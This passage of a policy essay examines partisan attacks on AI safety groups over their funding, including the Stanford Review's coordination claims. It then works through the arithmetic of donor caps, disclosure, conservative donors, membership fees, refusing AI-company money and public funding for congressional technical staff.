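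Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after that disclosure. Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee and first among contributors to Obernolte's. US law bars companies from giving their own funds to federal candidates, so this money presumably came from employees or a company PAC. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one, which makes its timing less suspicious.

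The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios about AI catastrophe. This is the Review's best evidence. Coxon clearly arranged the interview in advance, and he or the newspaper may well have told a few sympathetic people what was coming.

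### Shared donors and coordination

Planning a resignation with a reporter and some allies is limited coordination, and whistleblowers in other industries do it too. The Review also makes a larger claim, that one network directed events from the July letter to Amodei's essay. Its evidence for this is mostly shared funders, which is weak evidence because the field has so few funders.

Suppose that Coefficient Giving funds half of all AI safety organisations, and that a reporter picks five that have never spoken to one another. The chance that at least one of them has Coefficient money is

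1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97.

The reporter would find a link 97 percent of the time without any coordination and perhaps every time with it, so finding one should hardly change his mind about whether there was coordination. The chance of finding a link rises further if he also counts old jobs, forum accounts and former roommates.

The same method works on the Review. Peter Thiel co-founded it as a student and later co-founded Palantir, whose chief technology officer compared AI safety with Marxism-Leninism. Anyone could link Palantir to the Review's article this way, but the link would not show whether the article is accurate.

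Encode is the only organisation with a visible part in both the July letter and the spread of Coxon's post, so a reporter testing the larger claim could start there. The Review found no message from a funder about the letter's timing and no payment to Coxon. It examined the letter's organisers but not its 1,300 signatories. If the letter mainly expressed the views of effective altruists, the signatories should have far more ties to the movement than colleagues in similar jobs who declined to sign.

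## Which funding arrangements could weaken the partisan charge?

Whatever party its donors support, an AI safety group can change how much money it accepts from each of them and what it says about them. The table compares six ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Who has tried it in AI policy | Likely attack | Evidence that it weakens the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming donors before critics do | Encode AI, the news outlet Transformer | Critics quote the list | None on naming them first |
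| Donors from both parties, with a limit on each | Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) | "Left-leaning cash" | One case, with mixed results |
| Conservative donors for conservative groups | Perhaps the Alliance for a Better Future, whose donors are unknown | "A front for somebody else" | Only plausible |
| Small donations and membership fees | Apparently no AI safety group | "The members are all effective altruists" | Only plausible |
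| No money from AI companies | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | "The philanthropists own AI shares" | Answers the profit charge, not the party one |
| Public money for technical staff in Congress | Government Accountability Office | "More bureaucrats" | Removes the donor, but only from advice to Congress |

### The arithmetic of "mostly funded by"

If a group with a $10 million budget gets $8 million from one Democratic donor, a reporter can accurately write that he provides most of its funding. That would still be true if Republican donors gave $1 million. He would supply 73 percent of the budget if their money were added to the existing $10 million, and 70 percent if it replaced some of his.

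A limit of 25 percent per donor would make that headline false, but the group would have to replace $5.5 million, or 55 percent of its budget. It could also keep his $8 million and grow until that was a quarter of the total. If a donor supplies a share *s* and the limit is *c*, the group must either replace *s* − *c* of its budget or grow by

*s* ÷ *c* − 1.

In this case, the group would have to grow by 220 percent, to $32 million. With a limit of 50 percent, it would need only $3 million in replacement money, and critics could no longer truthfully say that the donor mostly funds it. Under the stricter limit, the group could also survive if the donor left, so it could more credibly deny that he controls it.

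Neither limit restricts donors by party. If other Democrats supply the missing $5.5 million, Democratic donors still provide 80 percent of the money. Assuming the original $2 million came from people with no party record, at least $3 million of the replacement money must come from people who aren't Democratic donors for "mostly funded by Democrats" to be false.

Coefficient Giving's finances are much like the example. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, that over $200 million of the year's total came from donors other than her and Dustin Moskovitz, so the couple supplied roughly four-fifths. Tuna describes the new name as marking the organisation's change into an "explicitly multidonor organization".

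FAI says it caps each funder at 10 percent of its revenue, which makes it the best real test of such a limit. Lucas lists a $1.7 million grant to FAI from the Packard Foundation in 2024. If FAI received all of it in one year, its revenue that year would have to be at least $17 million to stay within the cap. If the grant was spread over several years, the annual revenue needed would be lower.

The ceiling did not prevent the Daily Signal's attack on "left-leaning cash". But the article also called FAI centre-right, named its conservative donors, and quoted its president, Zach Graves, as saying that it shapes its funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around". Anyone who read past the headline had reason to doubt it. FAI could not have prevented the article, but its mix of donors made it less damaging.

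In September 2026 Fox News ran *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), with a summary that called Moskovitz a "Dem megadonor". A group can disprove that it is "funded mostly by" a donor by showing the donor's share of its funding, but "tied to" would be true after a single small grant.

### Naming donors first

A group could disclose its donors by publishing each one's name and share of the budget before it starts a campaign, and keeping the list current. Disclosure costs almost nothing to administer, but it may drive donors away, and experiments on political advertising suggest it may also make the group's messages less persuasive.

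Disclosing only one donor may be worse than disclosing several. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that Anthropic itself announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action, while the recipient had not said how much else it had raised. Anthropic then became publicly identified with the whole network, although other people had paid for much of its work. Public First Action told Transformer that it does not comment on its donors as a general policy. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

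Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. In a discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He was talking about his election spending, but someone who funds AI safety work while the administration campaigns against effective altruists could reasonably feel the same.

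Whether the group benefits from keeping a donor secret depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose, using invented figures, that naming a donor lowers its support by 3 points among the Republicans who hear about it, and that exposure by a critic lowers it by 8. The expected loss from secrecy is then 8 points times the probability of exposure, so disclosure is better when that probability is above 3 ÷ 8, or about 38 percent. Nobody seems to have measured the actual difference for an AI group. Humans First kept the size of its loan private, but reporters still found the lender. Exposure is not inevitable, though, since many of Public First Action's donors remain unknown after an entire election.

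A group that has promised donors anonymity could still publish the size of each anonymous gift and have an outside auditor confirm that none came from an AI company or a major party donor. A suspicious reader might not believe the auditor, but would have a specific claim to check.

Passing money through an intermediary can protect a donor too, but it looks like concealment to anyone who traces the money, even when the purpose was administrative. Coefficient faces this problem when it advises other donors. A conservative group may truthfully say that it has no money from Moskovitz, but a critic can reply that staff at an organisation he mainly finances recommended the grant.

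### Conservative groups and their donors

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, has become less reluctant to fund right-of-centre work. In October 2025 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, announced that the foundation would consider a wider range of such proposals, case by case. He added that this was not "a huge update", because his staff could already direct these projects to other donors.

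The change makes it easier to start conservative groups, but it could also make them easier to attack. The Bull Moose Project already accuses the AI safety network of hiring Republicans as cover, and it could easily cite a new conservative group funded by Moskovitz as an example. Good Ventures' earlier reluctance discouraged founders, but it also kept Moskovitz's name off some groups' donor lists.

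Conservative donors would avoid this problem if they had chosen the cause themselves. A family foundation that already funds child-safety or national security work could add AI testing to its grants. Recruiting such donors takes time, and they will want a say in the agenda, so an AI safety group might have to focus less on extinction and more on children or China. An opponent would probably still look for a shared consultant or an earlier grant from Coefficient.

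Muehlhauser said that good conservative projects were scarcer than money to fund them. His critic replied that Muehlhauser's team never met most of the people who could do such work. Both may be right, since a funder with few conservative contacts will receive few conservative proposals.

Coefficient has since hired Caleb Watney, who has more of those contacts. It put him in charge of grants on US AI policy in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He had worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is associated with centrist Democrats, and at two free-market organisations, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. He said the work required "a rare balance of ambition and pluralism". His appointment is better evidence of Coefficient's intent than its 2025 statement to Roytburg that it supports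 "nonpartisan work", but the grants he makes will be stronger evidence than either.

Leicht, in *The Flood*, recommends a wider range of organisations, not just more donors for the existing ones. He argues that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" into politics provokes opponents. His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that combined safety rules with federal preemption. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan over preemption. Leicht, who says he liked the draft, worries that politicians with unusual combinations of views will conclude that safety groups punish compromise. If he is right, even a balanced donor list would not help a group whose positions suit only one coalition.

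### Small donations and membership fees

The group in the example would need 110,000 members paying $50 a year to replace $5.5 million. If one in 100 people who see its membership appeal joins, it would have to reach 11 million people and pay for that outreach before the fees arrive. Members also leave, so it would have to keep recruiting.

Besides giving money, members could call their own representatives. Spread evenly, 110,000 members come to about 250 in each House district, and a congressman who doubts a foundation's motives may still take a constituent's call. But the first people to join would probably already care about AI safety, and many would lean left. Critics would point it out if most of them lived around San Francisco and Boston.

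Individual giving in the field does not yet look like this. The Anthropic employees whose campaign donations Transformer counted gave an average of over $12,500 each. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) offers a guide for individual donors, including people with small sums to give. His list could bring groups a few more independent donors, but far fewer than 110,000.

### Refusing money from AI companies

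A rule against AI company money has to specify what it covers. ARI's rule covers for-profit corporations, but not gifts from their employees, donated shares, or grants from foundations that own shares. These other sources will matter more if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, which could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to an estimate in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

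This money would dilute Moskovitz's share of Coefficient's giving. If Coefficient gives $2 billion in 2026, as Smith expects, and the couple again supply about $800 million, their share will fall from 80 to 40 percent. But a group that replaced a Democratic philanthropist with Anthropic employees would face a charge of self-interest, and would not fully escape the charge of party loyalty, since those employees also lean Democratic.

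Funding also raises a problem of independence unrelated to party. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face hack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public. Even an honest investigator may have a budget that shrinks when the companies it investigates lose value.

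In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents*. The shares were worth an estimated $500 million that November. The couple can no longer profit personally from them, but the amount available for grants still rises with Anthropic's share price.

Refusing all money from AI companies would be expensive. Without Anthropic's two gifts, Public First Action might have had about $60 million instead of $100 million. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which campaigns against big money in politics, said he would rather none of these super PACs existed, but as long as they do, he prefers "some money on the side of being ready to regulate AI".

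A research group that tests Anthropic's models has more reason than a campaign group to refuse the company's money, because people use the research group's findings to decide whether the company is telling the truth.

### Public money for technical staff

Congress could pay for its own experts by restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, expanding the science team at the Government Accountability Office, or hiring more committee staff. Even the $100 million estimated for a new technology office is small compared with industry's spending. Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying last year, according to Transformer, though not all of it was on AI.

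Other governments already fund their own AI expertise. Germany has kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so it could compete for staff.

Public funding is the only one of the six arrangements that removes private donors, but it replaces only policy fellows, not campaign groups. It is also still subject to politics, since the old office was abolished despite its balanced board. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute says voters often assume Congress has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more. Critics could also examine the new experts' previous jobs. Berger expects regulators to hire people whose training philanthropists paid for, so the donors' names would still appear on some of their CVs.

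### Will critics find another link?

Experience suggests that a group that changes its donors will still be open to attack over its past funding and personal ties. The Stanford Review used Encode AI's published list of supporters, and turned to old jobs and personal relationships where it had no such list. In February 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* attacked Coefficient over criminal justice grants that the organisation says ended in 2021.

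The LessWrong writer garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks funders worry too much about partisan groups. On this view, a politician who adopts a popular idea looks better, and the idea looks no worse. For instance, when Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right shared his post while insulting him. Trump also retreated on tariffs under intense criticism from Democrats.

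Those are cases that fit the argument, and tariffs raise prices that voters notice. Few voters named AI as their main concern in 2026, and fewer still have a firm view of model testing, so a party label can influence them more. The same post recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, so the disagreement about what to do is smaller than it looks.

The better reply to the objection is that a group needs an answer for undecided legislators, even if that answer doesn't satisfy its critics. Suppose that a testing bill needs five more votes and that twelve undecided senators each independently have a 30 percent chance of voting for it. The bill then has a 28 percent chance of passing. If a better answer about the group's funding raises each senator's chance to 40 percent, the bill's chance rises to 56 percent, even if critics still publish every hostile article.

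Nobody has shown that a change of donors sways senators. But a senator's aide who asks who funds a group would probably accept a list of eleven donors, none of whom gives more than a tenth of its funding, more readily than a refusal to comment. The aide can also repeat that answer to a colleague who has read only the headline.
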